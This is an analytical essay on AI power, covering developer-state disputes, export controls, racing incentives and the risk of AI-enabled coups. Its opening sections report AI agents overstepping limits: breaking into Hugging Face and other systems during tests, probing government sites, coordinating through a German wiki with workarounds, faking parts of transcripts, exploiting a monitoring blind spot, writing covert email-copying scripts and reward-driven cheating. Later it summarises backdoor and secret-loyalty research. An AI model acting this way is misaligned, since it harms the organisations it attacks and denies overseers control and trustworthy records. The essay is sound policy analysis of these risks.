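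Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried that the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent those days with evidence of an American attack and no explanation for it.

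The attack did not affect OpenAI's customers, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The main consequences for OpenAI were repairs and delay. It rebuilt the cluster, withdrew the model most responsible and moved staff to security work. It also extended its monitoring, which increases the monitored models' computing use by an estimated 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The damage was far smaller than that caused by NotPetya.

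### Government sites and other companies

The other known cases did less damage, but some became known only months later. In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* ("OpenAI's AI agents attacked the US Education Department's website"). The company said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

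On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that some agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Others found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only what was already public. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

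Other developers had similar trouble. Between April and July, Claude models got into the systems of three organisations from a test that an outside company had misconfigured. In May, Google's Gemini model breached three companies in much the same way. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists both cases and a third, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI has also reported incidents in tests run by outsiders, including one at Britain's AISI, which had deliberately left the internet connected to make the test realistic.

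In another case, agents used a German wiki as a message board. When its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, so the researchers who uncovered it think OpenAI knew, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not announce the activity at the time. It considers the wiki a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims it had not intended. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because that attack affected the security of OpenAI and other companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Reuters later learned that agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages, though without hacking them (The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used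 more sites than known* (2026)).

By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That count is a poor measure of harm, since an incident could be anything from a stray message to a break-in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe.

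### Why a race could reduce testing

A developer that tests for another month gives its competitors a month to catch up. Let a be the amount by which that month lowers the chance of a serious accident, D what an accident would cost the developer, w the added chance that a competitor takes the lead in the meantime, and V the value of the lead. The extra month pays when

a × D > w × V

Suppose a month of testing lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, an accident would mean a loss of 400 for the developer, and the lead is worth 100. Testing then reduces the expected loss from an accident by 0.05 × 400 = 20. If the nearest competitor is far behind and w, the chance of losing the lead during that month, is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 10 and the developer tests. If the competitor is close and w is 30%, the expected loss from waiting is 30 and the developer releases the model.

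The developer's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If an accident would also cost outsiders 600, the month of testing is worth 50 once that harm is counted, and skipping it is a mistake even in the close race. A law that made developers pay for such harm would give them the right incentive, if they could afford to pay.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more elaborate version in *Racing to the Precipice* in 2016. In their model, the danger grows with the number of competitors and with how much each hates to lose to the others. It also grows when competitors know more about one another's progress, because a team that can see it is slightly behind will reduce its safety precautions to catch up. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want rival states to be able to watch each other's projects.

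A large national lead should reduce the disadvantage of testing, since w is small when foreign competitors are months behind. But American companies can still push one another to hurry, however far the United States is ahead of China. OpenAI's closest competitor, for example, is probably Anthropic, which is also American.

### What the developers did

The record before July is consistent with the racing argument but does not prove it. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring takes computing power that a developer in a race would rather use for training, but OpenAI has not given that as the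 reason. It may have trusted the tests' isolation too much, a mistake that a company with no competitors could also have made.

After the attack, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the final stage of training for the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

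OpenAI paused model training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

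These decisions count against a strong version of the racing argument, in which no developer would dare to stop first, but not against a weaker one. A public break-in raises D, and it also raises a, because it reveals dangers that more testing could remove. Even a developer under heavy pressure would therefore stop for a while. OpenAI's two pauses came to about 25 days, roughly a fifth of the four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so it could pause without losing its lead over those models.

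Shelving a finished model is more expensive, and OpenAI did so because of how the model behaved in the company's own tests. This is the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety. The timing weakens this evidence, because the news came only about a week after the September escape, when Congress was already asking questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about an employee's remark to *Time* that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while".

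The heads of both companies have also called for the industry to slow down, which suggests that slowing down alone would hurt either company.

In the formula, a long lead is a reason to test more, because the leader can spare the time. President Trump drew a different conclusion from the American lead, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. If a government is never willing to give up some of its lead for testing, the lead does not make it safer.

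### Engineering failure or power without direction

Most of the break-ins have an ordinary explanation. They happened in tests where safeguards were off and isolation was faulty, and OpenAI had set its agents problems that may have been unsolvable. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives to customers, its models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. The agents were trying to raise their scores and showed little sign of any other aim. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune, said the agent that attacked his company "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part. On this reading, developers need better isolation and monitoring.

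Faulty isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Some recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the model mainly responsible and found that probing of forbidden systems had increased as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because cheating produced correct answers. Training also made the model persistent, and persistence is much of what makes an agent worth paying for. IT Brief UK describes another OpenAI model that worked on mathematics for long periods and took actions its users had not authorised. Tests before the rollout had missed the problem, which appeared during ordinary use by staff.

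Developers were only partly successful at finding and containing the incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, outside researchers uncovered the wiki, and Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare portal. OpenAI did contain the September escape, but when it then had teams of agents attack its improved defences, they found new ways to reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these and had found no easy route that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

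In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Accounts of the July records also differ. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use records other than those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site, used unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and let OpenAI remove confidential information. They wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

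The ordinary explanation accounts well for how little damage the agents did, but not for their willingness to break in. OpenAI can still switch its agents off, so it has not lost control in the full sense of the UN panel's definition. But it cannot yet train a highly capable agent that reliably stays within its task, so for now it relies on containment and monitoring to compensate.

Better isolation will test the two readings. If break-ins become rare as isolation improves, even while models grow more capable, the problem was mostly one of engineering. Agents learning to report an impossible task and stop would also support that reading. If agents keep breaking out of well-built tests, or do the same in ordinary use, developers are building power they cannot direct. Successful attempts to deceive monitors or avoid shutdown would be the most worrying evidence. According to The Decoder, METR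 wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedy addresses the cause.

A case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows why it matters to find the cause of an agent's misbehaviour. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist prompt injection, the use of planted text to hijack an agent. If that is right, a safety measure caused the misbehaviour, and better isolation would not have prevented it.

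## Who holds the power: the developer or its host state

When OpenAI's agents got out of hand, OpenAI decided when to stop and restart training, apparently without an order from Washington. Cai's account hardly allows for such decisions, because she treats American companies and the American state as one actor. Tracking People's Daily objects that the two often clash, citing Anthropic and Nvidia as recent examples. It concedes that some executives talk as if she were right, and quotes a manifesto saying that Silicon Valley's engineers are obliged to help defend the nation.

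One of Cai's examples, SpaceX's Starlink, fits her view badly. She calls it a vehicle for military intervention abroad. But in 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, although Washington was arming Ukraine.

If company and state are separate, each gains and loses different things from a blockade. In the earlier formula for export controls, the state gains time on a rival (V × G) and gives up future leverage (L), while the company loses revenue (R × Y). In the accompanying example, the country came out 100 ahead, but the company lost 200 and gained nothing. The company would lobby against a control that was good for the country, and could truthfully say that it was hurting American industry. Another company might support a control that hurt a competitor, even though it was bad for the country.

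Cai asks big powers to restrain themselves, but this remedy also becomes harder to carry out, because a government's restraint does not bind its companies. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, though no American law required it to.

### What each can do to the other

A host state can stop a developer from selling abroad, as the US government did to Anthropic for more than two weeks in June 2026. It can also refuse to buy the developer's products and tell government contractors to avoid them. In an emergency it can go further, as under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Apparently no court has decided whether the President could use the Act to make a developer retrain a model.

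The state can also prosecute developers. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force's stated purpose, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. A developer could therefore be a victim in one case and a defendant in another.

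A developer's power comes partly from its staff, because few people know how to train a frontier model and a government that seized the company could not make them stay or work well. In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. A developer also decides who gets access to its models and when to release updates, which matters because a model falls behind newer ones within months.

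Developers and their investors also spend heavily on elections, though not all for the same goals. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

A developer also gains influence when the state relies on its technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for critical work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

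Each side can harm the other's security by using these means. A developer that withdraws a model could leave analysts without it during an operation. A government that cuts off a developer takes away customers who help pay for the next model, which weakens the technological lead the government relies on. Even a threat does harm, because the agency starts looking for a second supplier and other companies become more wary of government work. The same logic applies when a foreign customer builds a substitute, except that here both parties are in the same country.

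### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the order of events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

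S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports the Pentagon's position that a private company could not dictate how the government used its tools in a national security emergency. The democratic argument for this is strong, since voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Anthropic answered that the law was out of date. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also considered its models too unreliable to choose human targets on their own. Congress could meet both objections by passing a law, because elected representatives would then set the limits.

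Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. But they are compatible, because an army that relies on a product has much to fear from a supplier that might withhold it. European officials had the same worry about the United States a few months later.

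On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company, according to Developments Today's *A court setback for Washington's crackdown on a major AI supplier*. This threatened Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million when its annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power and also sell to the military, so the ban as Hegseth described it might have put the company out of business.

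The letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in direct connection with the department's contracts. The department relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and a section of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with different results.

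In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the designation under § 3252 on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures instead appeared "designed to punish Anthropic". In August the court made its block on the designation permanent. It found that the government had misused the law and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

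On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while FASCSA covers "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. Judge Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent.

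The evidence of a risk was fairly weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model once it was installed. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it.

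This reasoning could apply to every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose limits on use conflict with its needs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued when it asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argued that he had skipped the notice the law requires, an omission the majority had considered harmless.

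MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, supported the request for a rehearing. They warned that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the FASCSA designation applies but the one under § 3252 does not.

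The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the night of Trump's order, and Sam Altman said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a company enforcing them against its wishes.

Claude Mythos Preview was different, as it had no equal when Anthropic announced it in April. Axios reported that month that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it despite the designation. The former officials also cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a sign of what could be lost through the exclusion. A developer has the most power over its host state when no other developer can offer something the state needs, but at the frontier such a lead rarely lasts more than a few months.

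### Who could defend themselves first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could have used the same ability, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, with up to $100 million of free use of the model.

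It named eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Britain's AISI tested the model within days, but the EU's cybersecurity agency waited about two months.

No law required Anthropic to consult anyone about this list, though it said it was discussing the model with American officials. Anthropic had effectively decided which organisations and countries could search their systems for weaknesses first. A European bank, for instance, had to wait while an American competitor searched its own.

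The list of partners was less biased than it looks, because people everywhere use their software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon that installs the update benefits as much as one in Ohio. Software written for a single company or government got no such help. Releasing the model to everyone would have been fairer in one sense, but it would also have armed attackers.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in late April that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. They were worried about security, and some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many without slowing the government's own use. In that dispute the company wanted to share its lead more widely than the state did, although Cai's critics might expect a business to protect its monopoly. Anthropic controlled access for less than three months. By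 the end of June, after the suspension, the Commerce Department was deciding which organisations could have Mythos 5.

### Nvidia's campaign to sell to China

Nvidia has made much the same argument as Cai, for commercial reasons. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. Nvidia said publicly that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and undermine the innovation that kept the country ahead. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls on China a failure, saying they had given Chinese chipmakers more determination and government support.

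Huang took his case to President Trump in person in July 2025, and within days the government agreed to allow sales of the H20 again. They met again in early December, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left the act out of the annual defence bill, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

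The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but other explanations are possible. Trump's adviser on AI, David Sacks, already favoured keeping foreign developers on American chips, and the administration was bargaining with Beijing over rare earths. Nvidia also failed to prevent two important measures, the H20 restrictions of April 2025 and the rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad. Although it could persuade officials, it still needed their permission to sell, and the government took a share of the revenue.

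American companies also disagreed with each other. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have helped it get scarce chips. Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and his company competes with the Chinese developers who would have used those chips. Each position matched the company's interest, so Huang's complaint about export controls and Amodei's support for them are both weak evidence of how the controls affect American power.

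In August 2025, some members of Congress wanted advanced chips to report their location, to make smuggling harder. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" and should never have them. The company needed foreign customers' trust more than any single permit, and those customers are more willing to rely on an American chip if the American government cannot track it or shut it down after the sale. If the state tightens its control over the chips, it could therefore end up with control over fewer customers.

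### Seizing power with AI

The disputes so far are over whether the developer or the government decides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine the worse possibility that a few people in either could use advanced AI to take over the state.

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, during the attempted coup in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection once it can replace soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers:

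- A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model would keep after the army or government adopted it.
- A small group could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A president would probably find the first easiest, and a company's leadership would probably find the other two easiest. The exclusive access doesn't have to last long if it is enough to win.

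One objection is that current systems are far from able to do this. A government staffed by AI would need robots or drones to replace its police and soldiers, and agents that work reliably for months. Davidson and colleagues describe future systems that outperform the best human experts, so the objection challenges the timing more than the argument.

Competition is a better reason for doubt, because a plotter at one company would face opponents with systems nearly as good. Several American companies are close to the frontier, and the best open-weight models follow within months. Davidson and colleagues answer that the lead could widen quickly if AI took over AI research, or if a government merged the leading companies into one national project. A president who already commands the army would also need a much smaller technological lead than an executive would.

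Secret loyalties might be hard to create. OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents within their tasks, and a plotter would have similar trouble making a model obey one person in every situation. But researchers have hidden simpler behaviour in models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The model still inserted the flaws after standard safety training. A plotter would still have to hide the training from colleagues, which is easier if few people check it.

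Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties and wide sharing of powerful systems. They also want rules against helping a coup written into models' specifications and government contracts. Wide sharing conflicts with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic limited a dangerous ability to a few organisations to keep it from attackers. The rules conflict with the D.C. Circuit's decision, under which the Pentagon may treat a model's tendency to refuse as a supply chain risk, because a model trained to refuse a president's illegal order could also refuse a legal one by mistake.

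If Davidson and colleagues are right, a technological lead could make the United States less secure even if no foreign rival reacted to it, because American officials or executives could use it to seize power. No such takeover has happened so far, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, Amodei signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

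The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check those controls, an external auditor is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to oversee the work. The signatories will meet to agree on standards.

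The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The quoted provisions neither require a company to show its audits to the government nor let the government delay a release. Each company chooses its own auditor. Consumer law may come closest to enforcing the accord, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead customers about what they do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that the planned meetings also carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI down.

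On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it first met on 15 October and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of those leaders, is to build a system for reporting them. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so for now the force can back its warnings only with powers the government already had.

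Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies accepted dates for carrying out their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by then. The dates make the promises easier to check, though a company could meet all of them and still hire a lenient auditor.

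### China and its developers

China's government has more control over its companies. In 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. Since August 2023, developers have had to register AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. In 2026 Beijing kept most of the H200 chips out of the mainland, although Chinese companies wanted them. Tracking People's Daily concludes that Beijing will put independence from foreign technology ahead of its companies' short-term interests. A Chinese developer could hardly expect a court to block government orders the way Judge Lin did in California.

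But Beijing cannot get good chips just by ordering companies to make them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips even though officials had reportedly encouraged it to train on Huawei's. Companies can also leave. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026. Other Chinese founders may now be less willing to sell to Americans, or may move abroad before they have built anything whose sale Beijing would want to block.

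## Strategies for keeping a lead at lower cost

The US government controls its AI companies less than Beijing controls China's, but it decides who may buy their products abroad and can make agreements with other governments. It could use these powers to deny technology to rivals, sell it so widely that few countries build their own, promise allies that it will not cut them off, or slow development together with China. Each strategy reduces some of the harms of dominance and makes others worse.

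### Denying the technology to rivals

The earlier formula for export controls valued every year of a rival's delay equally. The best argument for denying a rival technology is that some years matter far more than others. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that AI systems will eventually help build better ones, so a country that is ahead at that point might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A delay of a year or two could then be worth permanently losing the Chinese market.

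In the example for the formula, the control cost 300, and a delay of only two years was worth 200. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of those two years is decisive and worth 1,000 instead of 100. The expected gain then rises to 380, which exceeds the cost. It would still exceed the cost if the chance were 12%.

Nobody knows which year will be decisive, though, and a government cannot save the delay from export controls for that year. If China makes its own advanced chips by 2030 and the decisive year is 2033, the controls will have stopped working too early to matter, and Washington will have nothing left to withhold. Denial is also most dangerous if Amodei is right that a short lead could become permanent. This is the commitment problem again, because a rival that expects a permanent lead has a strong reason to act before that happens.

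The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres fits Amodei's argument fairly well. Its purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). A seller needs a licence if a data centre will give companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). DeepSeek used nearly three times as many chips to train V3. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so the government seems more concerned about frontier training than about Chinese commerce in general.

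Some critics think the United States denies China too little. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire questioned the Commerce Department's national security reviews after House Republicans released data on chip shipments the department had approved for China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have ended up in China. Export controls with many gaps delay China less but can still persuade it to build its own chips.

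The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that restricting access to technology too tightly would shut American companies out of large markets, probably slow AI development and endanger the American lead. It recommended sorting countries into tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland.

Denying technology to a rival also costs allies money. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) reports that Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of advanced lithography machines to China, although the Dutch manufacturer ASML, one of Europe's few technology successes, opposed this. ASML lost those sales so that the United States could keep its chokepoint.

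### Selling the whole stack

A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American chips, cloud services and models has less reason to build its own. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* recommends that the United States win foreign markets while China is still increasing chip production. China has few chips to spare for export, so for now it has trouble offering a complete alternative.

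President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes how it works. Groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value has to be American, and the models have to come from American-owned companies. The packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" lead one layer of a package in its own country, so a package for France could use Mistral's models on American chips.

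Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this was more than expected, but former Commerce officials told *Politico* it was far fewer. In November the department selected 33 groups under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The groups can get help with marketing and finance, and possibly faster export licences.

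The programme has so far produced a catalogue but no announced sales. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection brings government support but not a contract. A second route was due to open on 30 November for groups that form around a particular deal and supply only the layers the buyer wants. It may be more useful, since few governments want to buy everything from one group.

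The money may also be less than it appears. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the Export-Import Bank's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion, but that is a limit on loans, which borrowers have to repay. IFP, an American think tank that supports the programme, calls the programme's financial resources modest.

A separate agreement with Qatar shows more clearly what Washington gains from such sales. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out plans to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with conditions on who may use them. Up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company, which could keep running them after an embargo. American companies would operate the other 200,000 in data centres in Qatar, and Washington could order those companies to cut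 off a customer within hours.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, by Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), criticises the programme for approving deals that companies would have made anyway. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* warns that officials and well-connected businesspeople may favour their own projects. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised focusing on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategy requires.

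Controls and sales can work against each other in these markets. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large, contested countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. But the November rule requires new licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. A Brazilian company may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud than to buy its own chips. This makes Brazil more dependent, which is unwelcome to a country worried about its independence.

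The model of substitution explains why deepening a customer's dependence could backfire by making it less tolerant of threats. In the earlier example, a substitute became worthwhile at a 30% yearly chance of a cut-off. If the country moves its hospitals and tax offices onto American systems, its loss from a year without supply might double, and the threshold would fall to 15%. However, a country that never trains its own chip designers will find a substitute more expensive, which raises the threshold. The seller can rely on that effect only if the customer doesn't notice it in time.

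China's open-weight models are the main competition for the American programme, but they still need chips to run. The programme bans Chinese models from its own packages, but a customer who buys Nvidia processors can still run Chinese models such as Qwen on them. Supplying chips and cloud services therefore makes customers more dependent on the United States than supplying models does.

### Would Beijing let itself rely on American chips?

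The same reasoning has shaped policy towards China. According to Reiners, the Trump administration relaxed chip controls in 2025 because it thought that tight controls would only hand the market to Huawei. If Chinese programmers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Washington would keep both the revenue and the ability to cut them off later.

Tracking People's Daily doubts that this can work. It expects Beijing to use American technology when there is a short-term benefit, but not to become dependent on it. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200 chips supports this reading.

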